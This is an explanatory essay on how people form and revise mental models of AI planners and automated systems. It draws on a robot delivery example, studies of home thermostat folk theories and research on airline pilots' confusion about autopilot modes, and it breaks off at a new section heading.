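# Mental models of AI planners: how people form and revise expectations of what an agent will do

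## Background: a planner's own model and the model people have of it

A planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, usually the sequence it computes to be most efficient. People who work beside one try to predict its next step from their idea of its goal, what information it has and what it can do. For example, a delivery robot may have to bring a parcel from the mail room to an office by one of two corridors, one 20 metres long and the other 35. An employee who is watching expects it to take the shorter corridor, but it sets off down the longer one.

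The robot is working as it should. Its arm sticks out when it holds a parcel, the short corridor is narrow, and the robot plans on the assumption that it cannot drive through a narrow corridor with its arm out. The employee doesn't know about the arm. The robot plans with the agent's model, M_A, which consists of its goal and costs, its representation of the state of the world, and the actions it can take with their effects. The employee's beliefs about these things form the human's model of the agent, M_H, and she based her prediction on M_H.

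The example adapts a drawing in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) on planners that work around people. In the drawing, a robot avoids the straight route to its goal because its arm might hit the wall. Sreedharan et al. point out that behaviour can surprise people without being wrong or wasteful, as when a toddler makes the best possible move at chess. The surprise comes from a mismatch with what the observer expected.

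### What a planner plans with

Sreedharan and colleagues write a planning model as a list of five things, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is in the mail room" or "the arm lies flat". A state of the world is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. I is the starting state. G is the goal, which usually fixes only a few facts and leaves the rest open.

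A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, meaning facts that must hold before the agent can take it. It also has add effects, the facts it makes true, and delete effects, the facts it makes false. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is

(s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a)

which means: strike out the facts that the action makes false, then put in the ones it makes true. C gives every action a cost above zero. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the agent can take each action when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

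In M_A, driving down the short corridor costs 20 and has two preconditions: the robot is in the mail room, and its arm is folded flat. Driving down the long corridor costs 35 and requires only that the robot is in the mail room. The robot cannot fold its arm while holding a parcel, so the only valid plan, and therefore the optimal one, is the one that costs 35. M_H lacks the precondition about the arm, so both plans are valid there and the one that costs 20 is optimal. The robot and the employee have each picked the lowest-cost plan in their own model, but because the models differ in that one precondition, the employee's plan is one the robot cannot carry out.

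### Where the human's model can go wrong

The employee could also fail to expect the same detour because they are wrong about the robot's goal or costs. For example, the robot might also have to collect a letter from a room on the long corridor, or its cost function might add 30 for passing the busy kitchen, which would bring the short route's total to 50.

She might be wrong about the state of the world in the robot's model. Suppose the robot's map shows a closed fire door in the short corridor, but she can see that the door is open. If she assumes the map also shows it open, she is wrong about the robot even though she is right about the door. M_H is a model of what the planner works from, including its mistakes, so knowing more about the building does not help her predict the robot's behavior unless she also knows which facts its model lacks.

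The missing arm precondition is an error about what actions require and what they do. People can make the same kind of error about software agents. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a programmer who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip. The agent can read them, so the programmer may end up sending private data to an outside company.

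Finally, the employee might be wrong about how well the planner searches. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) separates the planning problem from the algorithm that solves it, and describes the algorithm by a property of its plans, such as optimality or only soundness, which means that the plan works. The employee could know every fact, action and cost in M_A and still predict badly, because she expects the lowest-cost plan from a planner that returns the first valid one it finds. Her error concerns the algorithm, which is not part of M_A, but it counts as an error in M_H because her predictions depend on it.

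This is different from a limit in the person's own reasoning, though the two are easy to confuse. If the robot has fifty parcels and six lifts to deal with, the employee may have M_A exactly right and know that the planner finds the optimum, but be unable to work out what the optimum is. Chakraborti and colleagues treat that as a separate reason why people need explanations. Correcting her model would not help her, because the difficulty is in the computation.

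A person's model can also be partial rather than false. Sreedharan and colleagues represent a partial model by marking some preconditions and effects as possible, so a model with k marked items stands for 2^k complete models. Suppose the employee is unsure whether the short corridor requires a flat arm and whether it requires a wireless signal. Her model then stands for four versions of the robot. If the arm is out and the signal is down, only the version with neither requirement takes the short corridor, so a careful person would hedge her prediction. With a false model, she would make a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong.

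People do not always mark the gaps in their models as uncertain, though. If someone has never thought about the robot's arm, her M_H simply omits it, and she makes the same predictions as someone who firmly believes that arms don't matter.

### Mental models

M_H is a special case of what psychologists call a mental model: a person's internal representation of how a system works or behaves, which the person uses to explain and predict it. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that people predict events in thought by translating something in the world into symbols, deriving other symbols from them, and translating the result back into an expectation. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers. It adds up oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum closely follows the height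 of the tide, although the machine looks nothing like the sea. An engineer who tests a bridge in her head similarly uses a model, which is cheaper than building bridges and sending trains over them. Craik also thought that every such model must break down somewhere because it differs from the process it imitates.

Philip Johnson-Laird independently developed a theory of mental models, starting from the question of how people understand what others tell them. His book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983. As *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes the theory, people build a small model of each situation that the words allow and draw the conclusions that hold in all the models. Reasoning is faster and more accurate when the words allow only one model.

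The models also leave out possibilities, which leads to predictable mistakes. In one problem, either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark is at the window and looking into the garden. Given that Jane is kneeling by the fire, is she watching television? Most participants wrongly said that this follows. If the half about Mark is the true one, then the half about Jane is false, and she could be kneeling by the fire without watching television. Participants had pictured how each half could be true but not how it could be false.

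These are temporary models, which a person sets up for one problem and then drops. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, distinguishes them from lasting knowledge of a domain, such as electricity or a machine the person uses. M_H is mostly lasting knowledge, though an employee who predicts one delivery presumably sets up a temporary model as well. Gentner cites evidence that lasting knowledge shapes the temporary models people build under time pressure. She also distinguishes mental models from folk theories, which are usually broader, but Sanchez and colleagues complain that studies of AI systems often use the two terms interchangeably.

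*Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) draws the most useful distinctions for work on machines. The target system is the thing that a person is using or learning. Designers and teachers have a conceptual model of it, which they make to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has a mental model, which develops through use and is seldom accurate, though it has to be good enough to get the job done. A psychologist who studies the user forms a model of that mental model, which may also be wrong. A planner complicates this because the target system itself contains a model. M_A is part of the robot, the designer's manual describes it, and M_H is the employee's version of it.

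Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on several types of pocket calculator while they thought aloud. All were reasonably experienced, but none were sure exactly what each clear key erased. They pressed the key several times before a new problem, even on calculators that didn't need it, and hesitated to press it in the middle of one. One woman refused to use the calculator's memory because she was afraid of wiping it. These users knew their understanding had gaps and made up for them with extra keystrokes, which Norman thought sensible because one rule then worked for every calculator. His observations were informal, but they show that a partial model need not produce wrong predictions and often makes people cautious instead.

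### Theory of mind and the three stances

A planner has a goal and information, and people already have a way of predicting such agents because they predict each other. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called this a theory of mind. An individual has one if he attributes mental states to himself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because it yields predictions about behaviour.

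Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. When the tape stopped, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to take cement blocks off a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff suggested that Sarah saw what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it, but they granted that this experiment could not rule out other explanations. She might have been completing familiar sequences, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done, which they called empathy. Empathy would require her to understand his purpose but not to have any view of what he knew. To test for it, they proposed changing the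 actor. If Sarah was only picking what she would do herself, her choices should stay the same whoever was in the cage.

Empathy in this sense may well have misled the employee. She would have walked down the short corridor herself, since she has no arm that jams.

Predicting the detour in the case of the closed fire door requires more, because she has to attribute to the robot a piece of information that she knows is false. Thirty years after the first experiment, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals of others and what others see and know, but that no study had yet shown that they understand false beliefs.

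In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) set aside whether a machine really has beliefs and asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He described three ways. From the physical stance, the player traces the machine's electrical state forward by the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but far too laborious to do. From the design stance, she follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, she assumes the machine has certain goals and information and works out the most rational move. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was still practical against the best programs of his day, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. He did not think it was the correct stance in any deeper sense. The same person can take the intentional stance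 as an opponent, the design stance when she rewrites the program, and the physical stance when she repairs it.

People can use all three stances to predict what the delivery robot will do. A technician who sees a flat battery predicts that it will stop halfway. A programmer who has read the route-finding code can calculate the route. The employee reasons that the robot has to deliver a parcel, knows both corridors and will take the more efficient one. M_H, as defined above, is the intentional stance written as a list, with the assumption of rationality in place of the search.

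Dennett acknowledged that such predictions fail easily. They depend on ascribing the right goals, constraints and information (including misinformation) to the agent, and on the agent's design working without lapses. He observed that when a prediction fails, people first revise the information or goals they ascribed, for example by assuming the agent didn't hear something, and only later doubt its rationality. He ran no experiment to test this. If it holds for machines, people will suspect a planner's search last, and an employee whose robot takes detours because it searches badly will keep imagining errands and closed doors to explain them.

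An observer who sees someone take a detour can explain it with many combinations of goal and belief. Dennett noted that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other. Later researchers developed a calculation called inverse planning, which infers what goals and beliefs would make the observed actions a sensible plan. A planner of the kind that Sreedharan and colleagues describe is easier to check than a chimpanzee or a human colleague, because its goal and starting state are written in its program. A researcher can therefore compare people's model of the planner (M_H) with the planner's own model (M_A) entry by entry. That comparison is much harder with systems that learn their own internal representations.

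### Knowing what it does and knowing how it works

After a month, the employee may have learned that the robot takes the long corridor whenever it carries a parcel. She can now predict it well, but she still knows nothing about its arm. She has a functional model, which covers how the system behaves, but not a structural model, which covers how it works inside. When the robot gets a shorter arm, her rule will fail and won't help her work out why. *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine lecture notes, gives the usual view that functional models are enough for everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks but are hard to acquire from use alone.

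Knowing how a device works can help people operate it as well as find its faults. Gentner reports an experiment by Kieras and Bovair (1984) in which some people learned how a simulated device worked and others learned only the steps for operating it. Those who understood the mechanism were better at finding faults, as expected, but they also operated the device more accurately. In another experiment she describes, such understanding helped people apply a procedure to a new device, and how much it helped depended heavily on how well the two devices matched.

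She uses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of the harm a missing structural alternative can do. The operators saw high pressure in the reactor's coolant, took it to mean there was too much water, and pumped large amounts out. In fact, the water was dangerously low and turning to steam, and the steam was raising the pressure.

### Four questions for any case

When a planner surprises someone, it helps to ask first what the person expected, in enough detail to compare it with what the planner did ("the short corridor" rather than "something sensible"). The employee's surprise shows only that M_H has an error somewhere, so the next question is whether the error is in the goal or costs, the state of the world, the actions or the search.

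To locate it, someone has to find out what she had in mind, so the third question is how researchers measured that. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many procedures for doing this, called elicitation. All of them infer the model from what people do or report about themselves, and none measures it directly.

The last question is what, if anything, changed the person's mind. The employee might watch more deliveries, or someone might tell her about the arm. Telling her is the idea behind model reconciliation, which gives people facts that, once added to their model, make the plan the best one. Or she might keep expecting the short corridor. Andrews and colleagues found researchers divided on how mental models change. Some think they develop gradually, and faster in people with little experience. Others think they change in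 spurts, and only when a new model is available to replace the old one.

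## The home thermostat: a wrong model that often works

A home thermostat is barely a planner. Its goal is the temperature set on the dial, it measures only the temperature of the room, and its only two actions are switching the furnace on and off. A correct mental model of it would be very simple, yet many people who use a thermostat every day have a wrong one.

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed 30 Michigan households about how they managed energy, then held eight more interviews with 12 people about warmth and thermostats. He was looking for folk theories, which people share and pick up from daily life, and he found two. Thermostats suited his purpose because nobody has to study them at school.

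People with the feedback theory think the thermostat senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so the dial affects only how long it runs. Heating engineers consider this theory simplified but essentially correct.

People with the valve theory think that the dial controls how hard the furnace works, as a tap controls the flow of water. Bill, a well-educated man who gave the clearest account, compared turning up the thermostat to stepping on a car's gas pedal. He was wrong about the actions in M_A, because he thought the furnace could heat at many rates, when it has only one. He was also wrong about the goal, because he thought the thermostat didn't have one. He believed the person in the house had to find a setting at which the heat coming in equalled the heat escaping.

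Suppose the house is at 56°F, its owner wants 68°F, and the furnace warms it by 6 degrees an hour. Someone with the feedback theory sets the dial to 68 and expects to wait two hours. She sees no point in setting it to 85, because the house would reach 68 no sooner and would then keep warming for almost three more hours. Someone with the valve theory expects more heat per hour at 85 than at 68, so she sets the dial to 85 and turns it down once she is warm. The feedback theory is right about the furnace, so the house takes two hours to reach 68 at either setting.

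Kempton asked Bill what the system would do at 68 and at 85, and Bill answered that you could feel the difference in the air coming up the vent. He said that if he were cold he might turn the dial up high for a while, but he also had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful, and that he ought to choose the final temperature and put up with the cold. When he followed his conscience, he used the thermostat exactly as someone with the feedback theory would, so a researcher who saw only his settings could have misjudged what he believed.

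### What the recordings could and could not show

Kempton's evidence on behaviour came from thermostat settings that Princeton researchers had recorded every hour for two years, from 26 families in identical New Jersey townhouses. He picked out two families. One changed the setting around 8 a.m., noon and early evening, when people's activities changed. The other changed it at least once an hour whenever someone was awake, and its settings ranged from 61 to 85°F. Kempton proposed that the second family held the valve theory, but he had never met either family and could not interview them. He acknowledged that a family arguing about the temperature could produce a similar record.

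For a follow-up, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, Kempton and his colleagues put instruments in seven Michigan houses and interviewed the occupants. The paper describes two of the households in detail. In one, a couple in their sixties had a regular daily schedule, and the husband explained the thermostat almost as an engineer would. In the other, Jonelle lived with her mother, three grandchildren and occasional guests, and the thermostat settings moved between 50 and 86°F with no clear daily cycle.

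In her first interview, Jonelle said the furnace switched itself on when the house had cooled, which sounds like the feedback theory. In the second, she described a "high heat" that came out at higher settings and compared it to preheating an oven. She seems to have held parts of both theories, as Kempton suspected most people do. Her case and the couple's fit the idea that beliefs about the thermostat guide its use, but Kempton chose both cases as illustrations and said they could not prove a causal link.

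His estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory is also rough. Of his 12 interviewees, two gave the theory in full and at least three in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house to the desired level sooner. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, the share who would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which comparable devices the researchers asked about first. None of these was a national sample. The students' answers suggest that some people have no settled theory and work one out when someone asks.

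### When the wrong theory gives the right action

Kempton argued that the valve theory serves its users about as well as the feedback theory does, and in some situations better. In cold weather, someone with the valve theory turns the dial up because she thinks more heat is escaping and the furnace won't make up for it on its own. She wouldn't need to do this with a perfect thermostat, but many houses are draughty and heat unevenly, so the outlying rooms do get colder and turning up the dial is the right thing to do.

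She is also partly right to set the dial to 85 when she comes home to a cold house. The air doesn't reach 68 any sooner, but when it does, her clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold, so 68 feels colder than usual. Letting the air get warmer than usual for a while makes her comfortable sooner. Kempton did not work out how large this effect is, so it justifies some overshoot, but not necessarily 17 degrees.

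The valve model is most useful for turning the heating down at night. People who think of the thermostat as a valve expect a lower setting to use less fuel, and it does. One woman told Kempton that her husband thought reheating everything in the house in the morning would use more fuel than leaving the dial alone. He correctly understood that the furnace runs intermittently, but he had no theory of heat loss.

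A house loses heat at a rate of roughly k(T_in − T_out), where T_in and T_out are the temperatures inside and outside and k depends on the building. Once the house is back at its evening temperature, the walls and furniture hold as much heat as they did at the start, so the furnace has replaced only the heat that escaped. If it is 30°F outside and the house stays at 65 for ten hours, the loss is 350k. If the house cools and then warms up again, averaging 58 over the same ten hours, the loss is 280k, a fifth less. The husband counted the fuel used for reheating but forgot the fuel saved while the house cooled.

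Kempton worried that converting everyone to the feedback theory could therefore waste energy, because some would reason as this husband did and stop turning the heating down at night. The feedback theory can lead to this mistake, but only when the person knows too little about heat loss. The couple in the follow-up study had the feedback theory and turned their thermostat down every night, and the husband correctly gave the smaller temperature difference as the reason. Jonelle's household, where Kempton found the valve theory, had no such routine.

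The valve theory leads people to waste fuel when they turn the dial up to warm the house quickly and then forget it. At 30°F outside, a house at 85 loses about 45% more heat than one at 68. Jonelle's family avoided this because somebody was nearly always home to turn the dial down, and Kempton found no evidence that they wasted energy. After a rough correction for the weather, the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the thermostat at one slightly higher setting all day. The main drawback of the family's method was the attention it required, since the house would have become far too hot or cold if nobody had kept adjusting the dial.

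### Why the theory is hard to dislodge

People have little reason to doubt a theory that mostly works. Bill had noticed his parents' furnace going on and off during the night, which the valve theory can't explain, and decided that theirs must be a more sophisticated kind. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had discovered the feedback theory during the interview, then forgotten it, and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Three other people said they had repeatedly tried and failed to convince their spouses that turning up the dial doesn't heat the house faster. Kempton thought they had tried to correct a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory that already worked well enough. He also had data suggesting that people arrive at the feedback theory on their own when they can see how the system operates.

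An experiment in Britain supports that idea. For her doctoral thesis, *Mental Models: understanding domestic energy systems and user behaviour* (2015), Kirsten Revell designed a control panel to correct common misunderstandings about home heating and tested it in a simulated house. People who used it formed more accurate models than people who used typical controls, and they kept the house at the target temperature for longer. This improves comfort but doesn't necessarily save fuel.

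### Timers, switches and old radiator valves

Other researchers have since proposed the timer and switch theories of the thermostat. Someone with the timer theory turns the dial higher to make the boiler run longer, while someone with the switch theory uses the dial only to turn the heating on and off. Both theories assume that the person must keep the temperature steady. Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, looked for all four theories among six people in similar university houses in Southampton. Most were overseas students with little experience of central heating. Each participant built a diagram of the system with the interviewer and then confirmed or corrected it.

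Three of the six had a broadly correct picture, including a feedback thermostat. One of the others used the thermostat as the feedback theory recommends without holding that theory, which again shows that behaviour is an unreliable guide to belief. Revell and Stanton also found timer and switch theories, but these matched what people thought about other heating controls. For the thermostat itself, only the feedback theory was clearly identifiable. A household's fuel use depends on how its members think all these controls work together, so asking only about the thermostat can miss mistakes that affect fuel use. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* reports from American interviews that many occupants used programmable thermostats as on-off switches, although a person can do this without believing the device is one.

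*Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial* (2022) reports a larger trial with the opposite weakness, since it had plenty of recordings but no interviews about how residents thought the controls worked. The trial covered 47 flats in Portsmouth over about a year, with a gap from July to October when the communication system failed. The researchers replaced the old radiator valves with smart ones that shut off the hot water when the room reaches a chosen temperature. They classed 24.5% of the flats as low users of the controls, 49% as medium users, whose behaviour resembled what the feedback theory predicts, and 26.5% as high users.

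These percentages are almost no evidence of how common each theory is, because the researchers formed the groups by cutting off the lowest and highest parts of the distribution of adjustments. About half the flats would have been in the middle group whatever the residents believed. The pattern within the high group is more informative. These residents changed the setting almost daily, often from one extreme to the other, and paid little attention to the weather. This is consistent with the valve theory, but the old valves had only two settings, fully open and fully closed, and the researchers thought it more likely that the residents were still using the new ones the same way. Two other facts may help explain the behaviour. Residents paid a fixed rate for heating, so high settings cost them nothing extra, and many complained that they could not get their flats as warm as before, even at the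 maximum.

### Teaching people how a device works

None of these researchers decided who would hold which theory, so they could not show that the theory caused the behaviour. Kieras and Bovair did decide this, in a laboratory experiment reported in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; Gentner cites the 1984 publication). They built a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of them first learned how the device worked.

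The explanation, taken from *Star Trek*, was that the panel fired the phasers of the starship Enterprise. Power flowed from the ship into a booster, then into two accumulators, and then into the phasers from whichever accumulator the selector pointed to. Learners given this explanation studied a diagram and had to pass a test on it. The other twenty learned the same procedures by rote.

The group that knew the model took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, while the rote group took 270. Over three tests, the last a week later, the model group was faster and carried out 80% of procedures correctly, compared with 67% for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair also made some procedures longer than necessary. A week after training, the model group used a shortcut in 48% of the cases that allowed one, compared with 16% for the rote group.

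Learning the model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved only about 760 seconds of training over the ten procedures. It also made learners more likely to fail to press the firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This error accounted for 28% of the model group's errors and 5% of the rote group's, or roughly 49 cases against 15, even though the model group made far fewer errors overall.

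Kieras and Bovair thought that the model helped because people could work out the procedures from it. They tested this on ten more people, who had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. On their first pass through the malfunctions, the five who knew the model tried an average of 9.2 actions per problem, and the five who didn't tried 23.1. Some in the second group decided that the device was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. With practice, though, the second group became just as efficient as the first, so the model's advantage was in finding the procedures.

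The training had included a story, some general principles and the layout of the controls. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) separated their effects in an experiment with 30 people. Those who learned which controls and lights sat on which power path needed 6.3 actions on average to solve a problem, whether or not they also heard the *Star Trek* story. People who did not learn the layout averaged 21.0. Among them, those who had studied the imaginary physics of phasers at similar length averaged 17.7 actions, compared with 24.3 for those given no explanation. That difference was not statistically significant, but with five people in each group, Kieras could have missed a modest benefit.

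The useful knowledge described a machine that did not exist. The booster and accumulators were fictional, and a laboratory computer read the switches and controlled the lights. The knowledge was still useful because the computer made the lights respond as they would have if power had been flowing along the paths in the diagram.

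## The airliner autopilot: experienced pilots who could not predict it

Unlike most people with a thermostat, airline pilots take courses on their automation, and they use it every working day. Yet when researchers tested pilots in the early 1990s, many could not predict what the automation would do in rare but dangerous situations.

Pilots enter a route into an airliner's flight management system as a list of points, with altitudes and speeds for some of them. The system works out a path and follows it by adjusting the flight controls and engine thrust. It therefore does more planning than a thermostat, though the pilots supply much of the plan. When air traffic control wants a quick change, the pilots can dial a single target, such as a new heading or altitude, into a separate panel.

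The system can respond to the same input in different ways, depending on its mode. In vertical navigation mode, it follows the altitudes in the typed route. In vertical speed mode, it climbs or descends at the rate set on a dial. Pilots select modes with buttons, but the system also changes modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the altitude at the end of a climb, or when it has to prevent something unsafe. For example, if a pilot in vertical speed mode sets a climb so steep that the aircraft would become dangerously slow, the system switches to a mode that maintains a safe airspeed. Short labels on the main flight display show the current modes.

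A thermostat's M_A hardly changes, but a mode change gives the flight management system different targets or different ways of reaching them, which replaces part of its M_A. A pilot therefore has to know which mode is on and what each mode does. An error about either can cause an automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Rosenkrans (2008) quotes two definitions of mode confusion, one for each error. The first is that the crew believe the system is in a different mode from the actual one, and the second is that they do not fully understand how it behaves in certain modes.

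*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes how confusion about an autopilot's mode contributed to a 1992 crash near Strasbourg that killed 87 people. The crew of an Airbus A320 wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The display read "3.3", but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where that meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night, the weather was poor, and the crew could not see the ground.

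### Questions planted in a routine flight

Sarter and Woods (1993) studied what pilots believed about the system in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They had 20 airline pilots fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits on scheduled flights, for about 1,000 hours on average. The other six were just finishing their training for the aircraft. Each flew with an instructor, who acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did.

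The observer and instructor also asked questions during quiet parts of the flight, so the pilots answered with the instruments in front of them. Sarter and Woods had based the questions and events on problems from an earlier survey and from training sessions. The scores therefore show where pilots' models were wrong but do not measure how much pilots knew overall.

The pilots handled routine tasks well. Fewer than six had any difficulty changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach to the runway.

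Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the throttle levers towards takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it, or they will move forward again. From 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, but did not mention the autothrottle. Their plan would not have worked, because pulling the levers back does not cancel the autothrottle's target.

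Three of the 16 realised their mistake when asked directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle. They knew the relevant fact but had not used it, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four who gave the right answer at once, one thought disconnecting was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. The pilots were only describing a procedure, and in a real takeoff some might have felt the levers move and stopped them, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the movement would be ready for it.

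The pilots also had to predict which labels would appear on the display during takeoff. One label shows that the autothrottle is setting takeoff thrust, and the other shows that the pilot can now move the levers by hand. Five pilots predicted both, twelve predicted one, and three predicted neither. Only five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used for breaking off a landing, becomes available.

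Later, the instructor asked the pilots how they would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control told them to turn away from another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Another seven suggested at least one way that worked and at least one that didn't, such as pressing the approach button a second time. With another aircraft close by, a pilot whose first method fails may not have time to try a second.

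On the final descent, the observer cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope marker and the guidance bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a failure.

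### What experience corrected

Experienced pilots did much better than new pilots on only three of the tasks. One was programming an unplanned descent to avoid traffic, which all 14 experienced pilots could do on the cruise page and five of the six new pilots could not. Another was using the lateral navigation mode to join a course leading away from a radio beacon. That mode only flies towards points, so the pilot has to create a point further along the course. Half of the experienced pilots and all six new pilots had difficulty with this. The last was predicting what happens when a pilot asks for too steep a climb, which five of the experienced pilots and all six new pilots got wrong.

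Experience also helped pilots avoid simple omissions. Five of the six new pilots forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would use a target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. With only six new pilots, the study could have missed smaller differences between the groups. The experienced pilots' errors are informative even without the comparison, because some of these pilots had flown the system for years and still did not know how to stop the autothrottle during an early abort.

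In a larger questionnaire study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which automation had surprised a crew without malfunctioning, and 178 gave usable answers. The quality of a pilot's explanations was unrelated to flight experience, even though captains averaged almost 11,000 flight hours and first officers about 2,400. It was also unrelated to where the pilot had learned about automation.

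How well the pilots explained the autopilot's behaviour depended heavily on the event. In the easiest one, the aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway and overshot, and 83% of the pilots who saw this question gave only acceptable explanations. A human pilot who approached too fast and at too sharp an angle would also overshoot. The figure was 49% for an aircraft that kept climbing after the pilot had selected a new altitude below it, and 21% for a descent in vertical navigation mode that missed its required altitudes. Explaining the missed altitudes requires knowing how the computer calculates a descent, and pilots cannot see the calculation.

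This pattern resembles what Premack and Woodruff called empathy, predicting another's behaviour by asking what one would do oneself. Pilots can predict the autopilot this way when it faces the same problem as a person flying by hand, but not when it follows a rule that has no equivalent in manual flight, such as ignoring new altitudes once it has begun to level off. However, Mauro and colleagues did not test whether pilots reason this way, and the harder events also involved more complex automation.

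### Looking at a label without understanding it

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the display, or may have looked and not understood it. Sarter later worked with researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois on a study that could be used to distinguish the two cases, described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). Ten captains and ten first officers who flew only the Boeing 747-400 made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers tracked their eyes, planted mode changes and other events, and tested the pilots' mental models of the automation afterwards.

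In one event, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, a version of vertical navigation mode, during the cruise. In this mode, the aircraft holds its current altitude instead of descending at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it hadn't descended.

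A brighter label might not have helped those nine pilots. They may have looked at the label without taking in its last three letters, or read the letters without knowing what they meant for the descent. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these two cases, so the researchers also asked each pilot how the versions of the mode behave. The researchers concluded that both gaps in understanding and poor displays contributed to the failures. Over the whole flight, pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels.

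### Why monitoring teaches so little

A decade before the 737 study, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why practice with automation might not improve people's understanding of it. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. She argued that operators need to understand the process well to deal with an unusual fault, but that they develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, which someone who only watches can rarely do.

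Watching the system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

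Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack their manual skills. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She argued from other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own, but the pilots' results fit her argument well. A pilot can make thousands of normal takeoffs without learning that the autothrottle has to be disconnected in an early abort, because each one goes as expected. People keep believing the valve theory of the thermostat for a similar reason.

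Pilots can also rely on a few familiar methods that avoid the parts of the system they don't understand, so they may not know that their knowledge has gaps. After the simulated flight, one of Sarter and Woods's participants said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Mumaw adds that a pilot on a scheduled flight usually has no teacher to ask, and that the system's behaviour can seem inconsistent because so many conditions affect it.

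With experience, pilots may even lose some of what they learned in training. *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) describes Denis Javaux's proposal that pilots leave training with fairly detailed models, then simplify them by forgetting rules they rarely need and merging similar ones. The autothrottle rule would be an obvious one to forget. The 737 study cannot test this because it compared different pilots and did not follow anyone over time.

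### Searching for surprises with a computer

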